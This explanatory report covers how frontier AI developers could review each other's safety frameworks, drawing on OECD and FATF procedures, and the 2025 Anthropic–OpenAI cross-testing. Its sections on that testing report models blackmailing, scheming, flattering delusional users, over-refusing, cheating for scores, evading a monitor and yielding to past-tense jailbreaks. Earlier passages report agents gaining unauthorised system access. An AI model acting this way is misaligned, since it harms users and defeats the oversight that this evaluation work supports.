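# Mutual peer review among AI developers and its conflicts of interest

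## What mutual peer review is and how it differs from other checks

In mutual peer review, the members of a body take turns reviewing each other against agreed criteria and recommending changes. Nuclear plant operators, audit firms and national governments have run such schemes for decades. Members know that the roles will later be reversed, whereas in the more familiar peer review used by academic journals, a referee may never have work judged by the author whose manuscript they review.

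In AI, the candidates for such a scheme are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. As of December 2026, they have taken some steps toward one. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they and Google are now planning a joint safety body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027.

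AI developers apparently have no public arrangement, with criteria and a schedule, for reviewing each other's policies, though a private one could exist. The closest arrangements have other purposes. The legal scholar Felstead (2025) writes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing safety non-profit, fund research and share information, but that very few details of the sharing are public. The planned Authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Six companies also signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 and agreed to meet regularly on safety standards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign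 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), but the article doesn't mention them inspecting one another.

### What there is to examine

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). In most of them, the company names a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new protections. The company tests its models against that threshold and promises to add protections or stop if a model reaches it. In the version METR examined, Anthropic's policy set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or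 nuclear weapons.

The two main kinds of protection are guarding the model's weights and limiting what users can get the model to do. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, so a thief who copies them has the model. Eleven of the twelve frameworks covered guarding the weights, and all twelve covered limits on use. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, eight gave conditions for halting development, and seven stated an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. That intention matters because a tester who gives up early will report that a model is weaker than it is, and every threshold in the policy then triggers late or never. A competitor that runs the same kind of tests would be well placed to notice the error.

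California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework.

Three other kinds of material underlie the framework. Test results record what a model did and under what conditions. Risk reports set out a developer's case for how much danger its models currently pose and why its safeguards are good enough. Incident records list accidents and near misses, and recent ones are serious. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems after reaching the internet from test environments, and Infosecurity Magazine notes that OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed testing incidents.

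The idea that rivals should see such records dates back at least to the expert survey *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), which included the statement that AI labs should report accidents and near misses to other labs as well as to governments. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still calling for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage developers to share information.

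### Policy text, compliance and the model itself

People use the word "review" for at least three different exercises, which Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) distinguish in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. An adequacy review assesses whether a safety framework, and the way the company carries it out, is enough to control the risks. A compliance review takes the framework as given and checks whether the company does what it promised. The third exercise is testing or auditing the AI system itself. A developer can do well in one and fail another, since a company that fully follows a weak policy passes a compliance review even though its models may be dangerous.

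The order in which reviewers take these up matters, because they cannot check whether a company has complied with a vague commitment. Homewood and colleagues point to OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, which called its own risk thresholds "speculative". They suggest that reviewers flag every commitment too vague to check, a modest task that a peer could do from the published document alone.

Tests of the model have the opposite weakness, because they can be precise but measure the wrong thing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn against judging a whole organisation from one component examined in isolation. A model might refuse every dangerous request from testers while the company guards the weights badly, or uses a more capable model internally that no outsider has tested. They therefore want auditors to examine security practices, internal use and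 how the company makes safety decisions, as well as the models.

Each exercise also requires a different degree of access. Reading a policy requires little more than the policy itself. Checking compliance requires internal reports, staff interviews, and sometimes access to monitoring systems or code. Testing a model requires access to the model, preferably before release. An accounting firm has to keep what it learns confidential, but a competitor also has to refrain from using it, which is harder to verify.

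### Five kinds of check

Mutual peer review is one of several ways to check whether a developer is behaving safely. The table compares it with four others in their usual form. Real arrangements vary and often combine these methods.

| Check | Who examines | Who pays | Who sees the result | Who can compel a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The developer's own staff | The developer | Managers and the board; the public sees what the company chooses to publish | The developer's executives and board |
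| Third-party evaluation | An outside organisation that builds no competing models | Often the developer, sometimes donors | The developer and anyone the contract allows; often a redacted version for the public | The developer's board, unless a law or contract gives the findings force |
| Mutual peer review | Staff of other members, often with help from a secretariat (the body's own permanent staff) | The members, through dues and lent staff | The reviewed developer and the body; practice on publication varies | Usually nobody, though other members can apply pressure |
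| Self-regulatory organisation | The organisation's own staff | Member companies | The organisation, the member and any supervising agency | The organisation, through penalties in its rules |
| Government regulator | Officials, or evaluators they approve | Taxpayers or a levy on industry | The regulator, and the public in part | The regulator and the courts |

In self-assessment, the reviewers have the best information about the systems but the worst incentives, because they work for a company that wants to ship them. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead, and say that close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts.

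Third-party evaluators are not on the developer's payroll, but the developer may still influence them. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts and can shape the timing, scope and publication of the work. An auditor that wants to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient, as Homewood and colleagues note, although it also has a reputation to protect. Evaluators outside the accounting trade also depend on developers. METR, for example, lists five companies that have given it access and tokens (in effect, free use of their models).

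This is also the kind of check now getting the most official support. The White House accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. The signatories have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. But the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The commitment to board reviews is even weaker. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to hold them by 31 January 2027.

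Some outside checks have no power beyond publicity. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a panel of reviewers graded developers and gave failing marks to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which has to act on the result.

A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry. The usual American example is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Brokerage firms fund FINRA, which examines them and can fine or expel them, all under federal supervision. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI counterpart in July 2026. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that developers would fund the body, but independent members would hold a majority on its board. Companies would at first voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Later, passing the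 body's tests could become a condition of selling in the United States.

Self-regulation through a body such as FINRA resembles mutual peer review in that an industry polices itself, but brokers under FINRA do not inspect one another. Rivals can still influence such a body through its board and budget, though they do not sit on the team that reads a competitor's files.

Only a government regulator can reliably act against a company that refuses to cooperate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral. Australia's government announced in November 2026 that it would introduce related legislation, with independent evaluation, rapid incident reporting and "significant penalties", according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). There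 is no draft law yet. The government made the announcement alongside the findings of a review into how an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government health website. It thought OpenAI had disclosed the incident inadequately.

Compared with these checks, mutual peer review uses unusually well-informed outsiders, but they have very little power because they can only make recommendations. Its value depends on how good the recommendations are and whether anyone acts on them.

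### The case for rivals, and the case against

The argument for using competitors as reviewers is that few others know enough. When Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of possible reviewer, they rated the big accounting firms, consultancies, security auditors and law firms low on AI expertise. Specialist evaluators such as METR rated high, but they had limited capacity and no experience of compliance reviews. Industry insiders doubt that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government tester, has the skills and funding to examine the most complex systems, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), though those insiders have an interest in the matter.

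Frontier developers have the staff and computing power for heavy testing, and they make different mistakes from one another. Felstead argues that joint testing can expose blind spots specific to one company, and that pooled computing would let smaller developers do safety work they otherwise couldn't.

The companies also share an interest in avoiding an accident, because a disaster at one would bring public anger and hurried legislation down on all of them. Each company worries that if it is cautious, it will fall behind a less careful rival. Credible evidence that the rival is keeping its promises should ease that worry. Felstead expects collaboration to give each lab a stake in the others' commitment to safety. This prediction is plausible, but the companies have so far collaborated very little.

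The case against mutual review also rests on the reviewer being in the same business. A harsh report can drive away a competitor's customers or delay its launch. Developers' frameworks also give the reviewer a less obvious stake in the findings. Six developers say they consider their models' risk relative to the risk competitors' models already pose, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research centre. A reviewer that finds a rival's released model dangerous therefore also makes its own next model look less dangerous by comparison.

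Confidentiality is a further problem. Homewood and colleagues worry that an outside reviewer might leak commercial information such as release schedules. If the reviewer is a rival, a competitor gets that information through the review itself. Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that restrict competition, which makes companies even warier of exchanging such details.

In mutual peer review, the reviewer is later reviewed. A company that expects a competitor's staff to examine its incident records in a few months has a reason to be lenient when it reviews that competitor now. Commercial rivalry pushes reviewers toward severity instead, but there is no reason to expect the two pressures to cancel out. Two large developers with much to lose from each other might go easy on one another while both are severe with a newcomer.

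Outside evaluators, as well as rivals, can get inside access to AI developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment did not require any of these competitors to inspect another. ETV Bharat reported that in September Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. As more developers grant such access, the claim that only a competitor can review a developer becomes weaker.

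Rivals therefore have a narrower role than their expertise might suggest. They seem most useful for criticising the text of a framework or the design of a test, because they know a great deal about these and need to see few secrets. Checking whether a competitor obeys its own policy seems to suit them least, since it requires long access to internal records and the reviewer may profit from the verdict.

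## How members of a body review each other's policies, step by step

The members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), mostly wealthy democracies, have reviewed one another's policies since it was founded, on subjects from the economy to foreign aid. Fabrizio Pagani of the OECD's legal directorate described the method in *Peer Review* (2002). The OECD's *L'examen par les pairs* (2003) condenses his study and adds the steps that the Development Assistance Committee, its committee of aid donors, follows when it reviews a member's aid.

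Each OECD committee has its own procedure, but every review involves a committee of all the members, the reviewed country, examiners from other members (usually two countries), and a secretariat.

### The OECD procedure

The members settle the criteria before any review starts. Most reviews measure a country against guidelines the members adopted together. Some add numerical targets, and a few check compliance with binding law, such as the OECD's convention against bribing foreign officials. The OECD treats agreement on the criteria as a condition of success, because a country that never accepted the standard can dispute it during the review. Members of the OECD's aid committee approve a written framework of criteria, which also lets them compare donors, according to the OECD's *DAC Peer Review Methodology, Updated 2023* (2023).

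Next, the reviewed country writes a self-report. It must answer the secretariat's questionnaire, so the secretariat decides much of what the report covers. The country must also hand over documents and data and arrange meetings.

The examiners and secretariat staff then make visits. In an aid review, they usually spend about a week in a country that receives the donor's aid, and later four or five days in the donor's capital. In the capital they meet the aid agency, often members of parliament and charities, and sometimes academics. The secretariat leads both trips and usually writes up the first, and the examiners comment on its text. Most examiners are officials who represent their governments, though some committees let them act in their own name. The OECD asks all of them to keep national interests out of their judgement.

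The secretariat also writes the draft report. One part analyses the country's performance and another gives conclusions and recommendations. The secretariat usually sends the draft to the examiners and the reviewed country first, then makes the changes it considers justified and circulates the draft to the other members.

The examiners lead a meeting where the full committee discusses the draft. In aid reviews, an editing session follows the next day, where the reviewed country can present facts that justify changes to the main findings. The committee then adopts the report, normally by consensus, or takes note of it. The OECD usually publishes the report, often with a press release. An aid review takes about six months from planning to the committee meeting.

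Follow-up mostly happens through the next review, which starts from the earlier recommendations. Economic surveys are repeated every 12 to 18 months, aid reviews every three to four years, and environmental reviews every six or seven years. AI developers rewrite their policies more often than that. Anthropic replaced the May 2025 version of its safety framework in February 2026, so a reviewer could find a different document even on the schedule of the economic surveys.

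The secretariat therefore writes most of an OECD review report. The peers choose the standard, steer the questions and argue about the draft. The OECD concedes that its staff may know the subject better than anyone else in the process. The most important practical lesson for a body of AI developers is probably that it needs staff who can write a competent report on a frontier model's safeguards. Otherwise, the reviewed developer's competitors would have to draft it.

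### Separate ratings for rules and results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards for combating money laundering and terrorist financing, runs a more demanding version called mutual evaluation. The procedures that FATF (2022) published for its current round divide each evaluation into technical compliance, which covers whether the required laws and institutions are in place and in force, and effectiveness, which covers whether they work. A country that requires banks to report suspicious payments but never reads the reports could do well on technical compliance and badly on effectiveness.

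For technical compliance, the assessors concentrate on the FATF recommendations where the country's framework or the FATF's standards have changed since the last review. They mark each criterion under these recommendations as met, mostly met, partly met or not met. For the other recommendations, the secretariat compiles findings from earlier reports. Each recommendation has an overall rating, from compliant to non-compliant. Effectiveness has separate ratings for eleven results that a working system should produce. The country has to demonstrate both compliance and effectiveness. Only measures in force by the end of the visit count, which excludes bills that parliament has yet to pass.

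The OECD makes a similar split in its reviews under the anti-bribery convention, but in separate phases. According to the OECD, reviewers first examine whether a country's legal texts meet the convention's standard, then look at enforcement in a later phase.

Both arrangements would suit AI safety frameworks, since reviewers need far less access to rate a written promise than to find out whether it works. A body could start by rating the text, then add a separate rating of how well it works in practice once members had agreed on access. A single combined grade would let a developer make up for poor practice with good drafting.

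Assessors from other members have a larger role at the FATF than examiners do at the OECD. A team usually has five or six experts, including at least one each in law, finance and law enforcement. The secretariat drafts the technical annex from the team's analysis, but the assessors are responsible for the main report. They typically spend 13 to 16 working days in the country, and can ask to meet banks and other businesses without a government official present. Three reviewers, generally two from the FATF and one from another assessment body, then check the draft for quality and consistency with earlier reports. None comes from the same country as an assessor. They cannot change the draft themselves, but the assessors must respond to every substantive comment.

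These reviews take a lot of time and staff. In the October 2024 text of its procedures, which it amended again in June 2026, the FATF allows at least 29 weeks between the end of the visit and the plenary, the meeting of all members. The plenary discussion lasts three to four hours on average. Every member has to lend experts, and one that has fallen short by June 2031 will have to pay for the labour it failed to provide. The FATF does complete evaluations, and its plenary adopted those of Canada and Türkiye in June 2026 (FATF, 2026).

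The FATF's president sends the responsible minister a list of the most important actions recommended in the adopted report. Under the rules FATF (2022) adopted for this round, countries then have three years to act, and those with the worst gaps risk being put on the public "grey list".

### Where a reviewed member can get a finding softened

A reviewed member can first influence the review when the parties decide what it will cover. An OECD economic survey typically has two special chapters, and the staff negotiate the topics with the country's authorities, according to *The OECD reviews New Zealand today* (2015), a post on the New Zealand economics blog Croaking Cassandra.

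Iannantuoni, Dietrich and Reinsberg (2022) used statistics to study which countries served as examiners for the aid committee from 1962 to 2020 and which aid recipients its reviewers visited from 1996 to 2020. They found that the OECD's own bureaucratic process drove the choice of examiners, but the reviewed donors' preferences shaped where reviewers went. This fits the written rules, which let the donor pick the destination in consultation with the secretariat. An AI developer with the same freedom could offer its tidiest product for inspection and keep reviewers away from the models its own staff use. The FATF's assessors are somewhat better placed, because they try to agree the areas of focus with the country but make the final decision.

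The reviewed member can next influence the review by commenting on the draft. Members need to see drafts because outsiders make mistakes. Croaking Cassandra notes that OECD survey drafts often contain factual errors and misunderstandings, which the parties usually fix easily. But members can also use their comments to argue for kinder wording. At the FATF, a country can comment on two drafts of the technical annex and two drafts of the report, and then meets the assessors face to face to settle any remaining issues.

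Review bodies differ in who can see how a draft report changed. The FATF gives the three reviewers who check the draft a copy of the country's comments on the first draft, so they can tell whether a criticism was removed at the country's request. At the OECD, the secretariat usually adjusts the draft before the wider membership receives it, and the other members may never know that a harsher version existed. An AI body could easily avoid the OECD's problem by circulating the reviewed developer's comments with the revised draft.

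A less obvious way to influence a review is to shape its agenda. A FATF plenary debates only a few issues from each report, usually five and at most seven. The chairs of a working group choose them after talking to the country under review and the assessors. A country that dislikes a rating will want it on the list, since a rating that nobody discusses will probably stand. The FATF tries to keep the secretariat staff who worked on the report out of the selection.

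The last opportunity to influence a report is its adoption. If adoption requires consensus, a single objection can stop the report. The OECD calls undue influence by the reviewed country the greatest threat to a review's credibility, and insists that the country must not be able to block all or part of the final report. That is hard to reconcile with the OECD's description of the normal process, in which members adopt reports by consensus and the reviewed country helps negotiate the text. Even without a formal veto, a country can influence the wording if other members want its cooperation.

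At the FATF, by contrast, the plenary can order a change to the assessors' text only by consensus. A single objection can therefore stop the reviewed country from softening a sentence, or stop other members from making the report harsher at a late stage. This seems the better model for AI developers because it puts the burden of persuasion on whoever wants to alter the reviewers' text.

Either rule needs a reasonably large membership. If three companies form a body and two of them examine the third, no uninvolved member is left to judge the report. At OECD and FATF review meetings, most people are neither examining nor being examined.

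### What criteria for AI safety frameworks could look like

Outsiders have written criteria that AI developers could adapt for reviewing each other. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management.

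They took their criteria from risk management in established high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight:

- Risk identification: how a company finds and describes the ways its models could cause harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, and which measurements would show that a model has gone past that level.
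- Risk treatment: its safeguards, and how it checks that they work.
- Risk governance: who decides, who checks the decision, and what the public gets to know.

Each criterion has a checklist. One checklist, for example, requires the company to state the maximum risk it will accept in each area, which could be a scenario, a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25, 50, 75 or 90% for increasingly full treatment, and 100% for exemplary treatment. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Two researchers divided up the first round of scoring, and two more checked all the results for consistency. For each of the 780 scores, they published the passage they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. A reviewed company could use this material directly and also contest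 it.

The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Stelling and colleagues point out that the standard is deliberately ambitious and that AI risk management is a young field, so the gaps between companies and between topics are more informative than how far the scores fall short of 100%.

Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, meaning a team inside the company that checks whether other departments follow the rules. Their frameworks give internal auditors no role in AI safety. The companies may still have internal auditors, since several of the twelve are large listed firms, which normally do. A peer reviewer could find out whether auditors review the framework by asking for their latest report on it.

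The most useful idea for mutual review is the "peer ceiling", the score a developer would reach by adopting the best provision that any of the twelve had written on each criterion. If $s_{ij}$ is company $i$'s score on criterion $j$, and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight (with all the weights adding up to 1), then

$$\text{peer ceiling} = \sum_j w_j \max_i s_{ij}$$

Suppose two companies are scored on two equally weighted criteria. One gets 50% and 10%, and the other gets 10% and 50%. Each averages 30%, but combining the better score on each criterion gives a ceiling of 50%. For the twelve real frameworks, the ceiling was 51%, almost three times the median.

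| Group of criteria | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

A developer finds it hard to dismiss a recommendation as impractical when a competitor has already made the same commitment. The companies could learn a great deal from each other about governance but much less about risk analysis, where a body that judged its members only by the industry's best practice would approve weak work. It would also need criteria from outside the industry.

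The ceiling measures only what companies have written. Stelling and colleagues did not check whether any of the provisions worked or whether the companies kept to them. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety document even though its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. They also did not test whether the twelve companies' best provisions would fit together in a single policy.

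Different criteria can also produce a very different ranking. Meta (21%) finished just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%) in this study, while AI Lab Watch, a website that also counts evidence beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had also helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this, and anyone can check their published reasoning. Still, disputes over criteria and conflicts of interest would be far more heated if competitors did the scoring. The OECD warns that when countries have not clearly accepted the rules of a ranking, a review can turn into a diplomatic quarrel over rank. A new body of AI developers would probably do better to publish findings on each criterion without ranking its members.

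### A worked example: reviewing a rule for pausing a deployment

Pausing is a good test case because the existing rules are loose. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like a pause, and the frameworks don't make clear who has the final say.

In this hypothetical example, seven developers have formed a body with a small secretariat, and it is developer A's turn for review. Developers B and C each supply an examiner. A's framework contains this rule: "If testing indicates that a deployed model has reached our cyberattack threshold, we may consider pausing deployment as appropriate."

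**Criteria.** The members have already agreed on what a pause rule should contain:

1. It names the test result that triggers it.
2. It commits the company to act.
3. It names the person who decides, and anyone who can overrule that person.
4. It sets a deadline for acting.
5. It lists what the company must show before it restores access.

Separately, the reviewers rate whether A followed its rule during the past year.

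**Documents.** The secretariat asks for the current framework and the two versions before it, the past year's test reports, the record of every decision to keep a model running after a worrying result, and any internal audit of the process. Its staff read the test reports and decision records. The examiners from B and C get all three versions of the framework and a summary of the rest that omits release dates and technical methods. This lets them judge the rule well without holding a competitor's files.

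**Self-report and scope.** A reports that testing raised one alert during the year and that its staff dealt with it. A suggests that the review cover its consumer chatbot. C's examiner asks to add the service A sells to other businesses, because those customers have built products on the model and A would be most reluctant to cut them off. The secretariat includes both in the review.

**Visit.** Secretariat staff separately interview the head of testing, the head of product and an engineer on call. They ask each one who decides what happens next if a test result crosses the threshold on a Friday evening, and get three different answers. They also find in the records that a model's score crossed the threshold on 3 March and that A added a filter against misuse on 12 March. The model stayed available throughout, and nobody recorded a decision to leave it running.

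**Draft.** The secretariat writes the draft and the examiners comment on it. A's rule meets the first criterion because it names a threshold, but it fails the other four. The draft gives A the lowest rating for practice because the company left the model running for nine days without a recorded decision. It recommends that A suspend access within 24 hours of any test result above the threshold.

**A's comments.** A shows that the result of 3 March came from a faulty scoring script and that the model first crossed the threshold in a proper test on 7 March. The secretariat checks this and changes nine days to five. A also asks to replace "did not pause the deployment" with "managed the risk through additional safeguards". The secretariat refuses because A had no additional safeguard until 12 March, but it prints A's explanation in a note. A supported the date change with new evidence, while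 the second request would only have softened the description of the same facts.

**Discussion.** All seven members receive the draft together with A's comments. Developer D objects to the 24-hour limit because repeating a test properly can take two days, it says. This is a fair technical point, but D also has a reason to want a weak precedent, since its own framework has a "may consider" clause and it will be under review next year. The examiners propose starting the 24 hours when A confirms the result and giving A only three days to confirm it, which addresses the technical point and concedes little else. A tries once more to remove "did not pause the deployment". Developer E does not agree to the change, so the sentence stays under the FATF's rule on changes, which the body follows.

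**Final recommendation.** The members adopt this text:

> Within three months, A should replace "may consider pausing" with a commitment to suspend outside access to a model within 24 hours of confirming a result above the threshold. A should confirm or rule out such a result within three days. The framework should name the officer who decides and a second officer from outside the product division, who must approve any return to service after seeing test evidence that the new safeguards work. A should rehearse the procedure within six months and give the secretariat the record.

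**Publication and follow-up.** The body publishes the two ratings and the recommendation, but not the details of the March alert. Three months later the secretariat can check the new wording in a few minutes, but finding out whether A would switch off a profitable model will take longer. If no test crosses the threshold in the meantime, the only evidence will be the rehearsal, whose date A will have known in advance.

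## What AI developers have tested and shared with each other

AI developers have publicly come closest to reviewing each other in an exchange of tests between Anthropic and OpenAI. In June and early July 2025, each company ran its in-house safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI (2025) describes its tests of Anthropic's models.

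Anthropic tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer directly, and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. All six models are now long out of date, so the results are useful mainly for what they show about the method. OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the reports appeared, and by December 2026 outside testers were examining GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

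Both companies ran their tests through the public API, the connection that lets any paying customer's software send requests to a model. Each relaxed some of its models' external safety filters because they would have interrupted the tests. The results therefore apply to the models with those filters relaxed, and ChatGPT or the Claude app might have blocked some of the same requests. Access was also slightly unequal, because OpenAI could read Claude's written reasoning and quoted it at length, while Anthropic had to leave out every test that depends on reading a model's private reasoning.

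### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

Anthropic's largest test used one AI to examine another. A version of Claude Opus 4 trained only to be helpful played the user and made up the surroundings, including files and software tool output. It worked from about 250 starting instructions. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

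GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst on misuse. The tester gave them a system prompt (standing instructions a business sets before a customer types anything) that encouraged them to cooperate. They then gave detailed help to simulated users who asked about making drugs and bombs or planning terrorist attacks, often after a simple direct request. In another conversation, GPT-4.1 recommended moving a 68-year-old widow's savings into risky products that would raise the adviser's fees from about 1% to around 3% a year. Claude Opus 4 behaved similarly at times but resisted more. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were the most cautious.

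Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. The worst cases involved simulated users who seemed delusional. A model would usually suggest seeking help at first, then begin encouraging the user's beliefs after a few more turns. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often. o3 instead refused too much, scoring high for unnecessary refusal in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

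Anthropic also ran invented workplace scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone. After the scenarios were adapted to work with reasoning models, o3 chose blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Because of these changes, Bowman and colleagues warn against comparing those rates with other models'. In a separate test of whether a model could carry out a harmful task without a monitor noticing, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but most of the gap probably arose because Anthropic's test software discarded the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between turns.

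### What OpenAI found in Anthropic's models

OpenAI first tested whether the models would follow the system prompt when a user tried to override it. In one test, the system prompt contained a password and the user tried to extract it. o3 and both Claude models got perfect scores. The Claude models did better than the other models when a user's request conflicted with the system prompt.

The Claude models did less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in roughly 20 ways. One of the most effective against Claude was to put the question in the past tense. When OpenAI asked which tactics for promoting racism *had been* most effective, both Claude models gave a list, with a disclaimer about its educational purpose, while o3 and o4-mini resisted.

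On tests of hallucination, meaning confident false statements, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often and made more mistakes. OpenAI had turned off web browsing, which made the questions much harder. On one set of short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers, so they differed mainly in how often they answered. Suppose two models are right half the time when they answer. If one answers 30 questions out of 100, it gives 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones. If the other answers all 100, it gives 50 of each. A company's preference between them will depend on whether it counts errors or correct answers. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba thought the right balance lay somewhere between the two companies' approaches, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner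 on Rare Joint Safety Tests*.

In the last group of tests, OpenAI looked for scheming, such as breaking a promise to a supervisor or lying about finished work. It ran 13 scenarios 100 times each. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, and OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models overall.

### The exercise as a peer review

OECD members agree on criteria before a review starts. In this exercise, each reviewer instead picked tests it had already built and changed them as little as possible, which distorted the results in opposite directions.

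Each company's tests were probably harder on its own models. OpenAI's staff found the conversations for one test by attacking OpenAI's own models, then replayed them word for word to Claude. They also developed most of the scheming scenarios against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. Anthropic designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults. A rival's model may have different faults that such tests miss.

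Anthropic's testing software favoured its own models. Anthropic ran most of its tests in a text-only setup that it had optimised for Claude, instead of using OpenAI's standard method for tool use. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of conversations, most often by announcing that they would use a tool and then stopping. Bowman and colleagues think this made the results on deception and self-preservation less clear but had little effect on those for misuse or sycophancy. Anthropic left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, because its software could not easily run the model.

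Both companies acknowledged these problems. OpenAI said it was not aiming for "apples-to-apples comparisons", and Anthropic asked readers to focus on broad impressions. In future reviews, the reviewed developer could avoid some of these problems by checking that its model runs properly in the reviewer's software before any scoring. Developers could also leave comparisons to a firm with no model of its own. The start-up Gray Swan recently ran 25 scenarios on many companies' models to measure how often the models cheated on a task to get a high score. UA.News reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, Gray Swan has ties to one developer, Nvidia, with which it built 12 other safety tests.

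The reviewers seem to have tried to be fair. OpenAI's automatic grader gave the Claude models slightly lower jailbreak scores than o3 and o4-mini. Staff then read the answers, concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors, and published that conclusion. In one case, Claude Opus 4 had told a prejudiced landlord to apply lawful criteria equally to every tenant, and the grader had marked the answer as a failure. OpenAI also left out a layer of instructions that improves its own models' scores, because Claude has no equivalent. Anthropic reported that o3 and o4-mini were overall as well aligned as its own models or better.

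This is encouraging evidence that competitors can review each other's models, but the stakes were low. Every model was already on sale, so a bad result could not delay a launch. OpenAI could also respond to the harshest findings, which were about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, by pointing to the newer GPT-5.

Each company saw the other's findings before publication, which Anthropic says was meant to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings. That is sensible, but neither report includes the other company's comments, so readers cannot tell whether either company asked for softer wording. No uninvolved party was there to judge disagreements. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, helped arrange the exercise, but Apollo had also helped OpenAI design the scheming tests.

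In the terms Homewood and colleagues use, the exercise was purely a test of AI systems, with no review of adequacy or compliance. Neither company assessed the other's policies, its safety framework, how securely it stored model weights, or who could stop a release. The exercise also produced no list of recommendations. The closest it came was OpenAI's suggestion that future work pay specific attention to Claude's refusals.

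It is also hard to find a change that either company made because of the other's findings. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 improved on sycophancy, hallucination and misuse, but it launched the model about a month after the tests and said Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 made significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy, and that new system prompts should also reduce sycophancy. It did not credit OpenAI's tests with either improvement. Each company benefited most clearly from acting as a reviewer. Anthropic said that testing OpenAI's models had helped it improve its own tools, and OpenAI said it had re-examined some of its internal tests.

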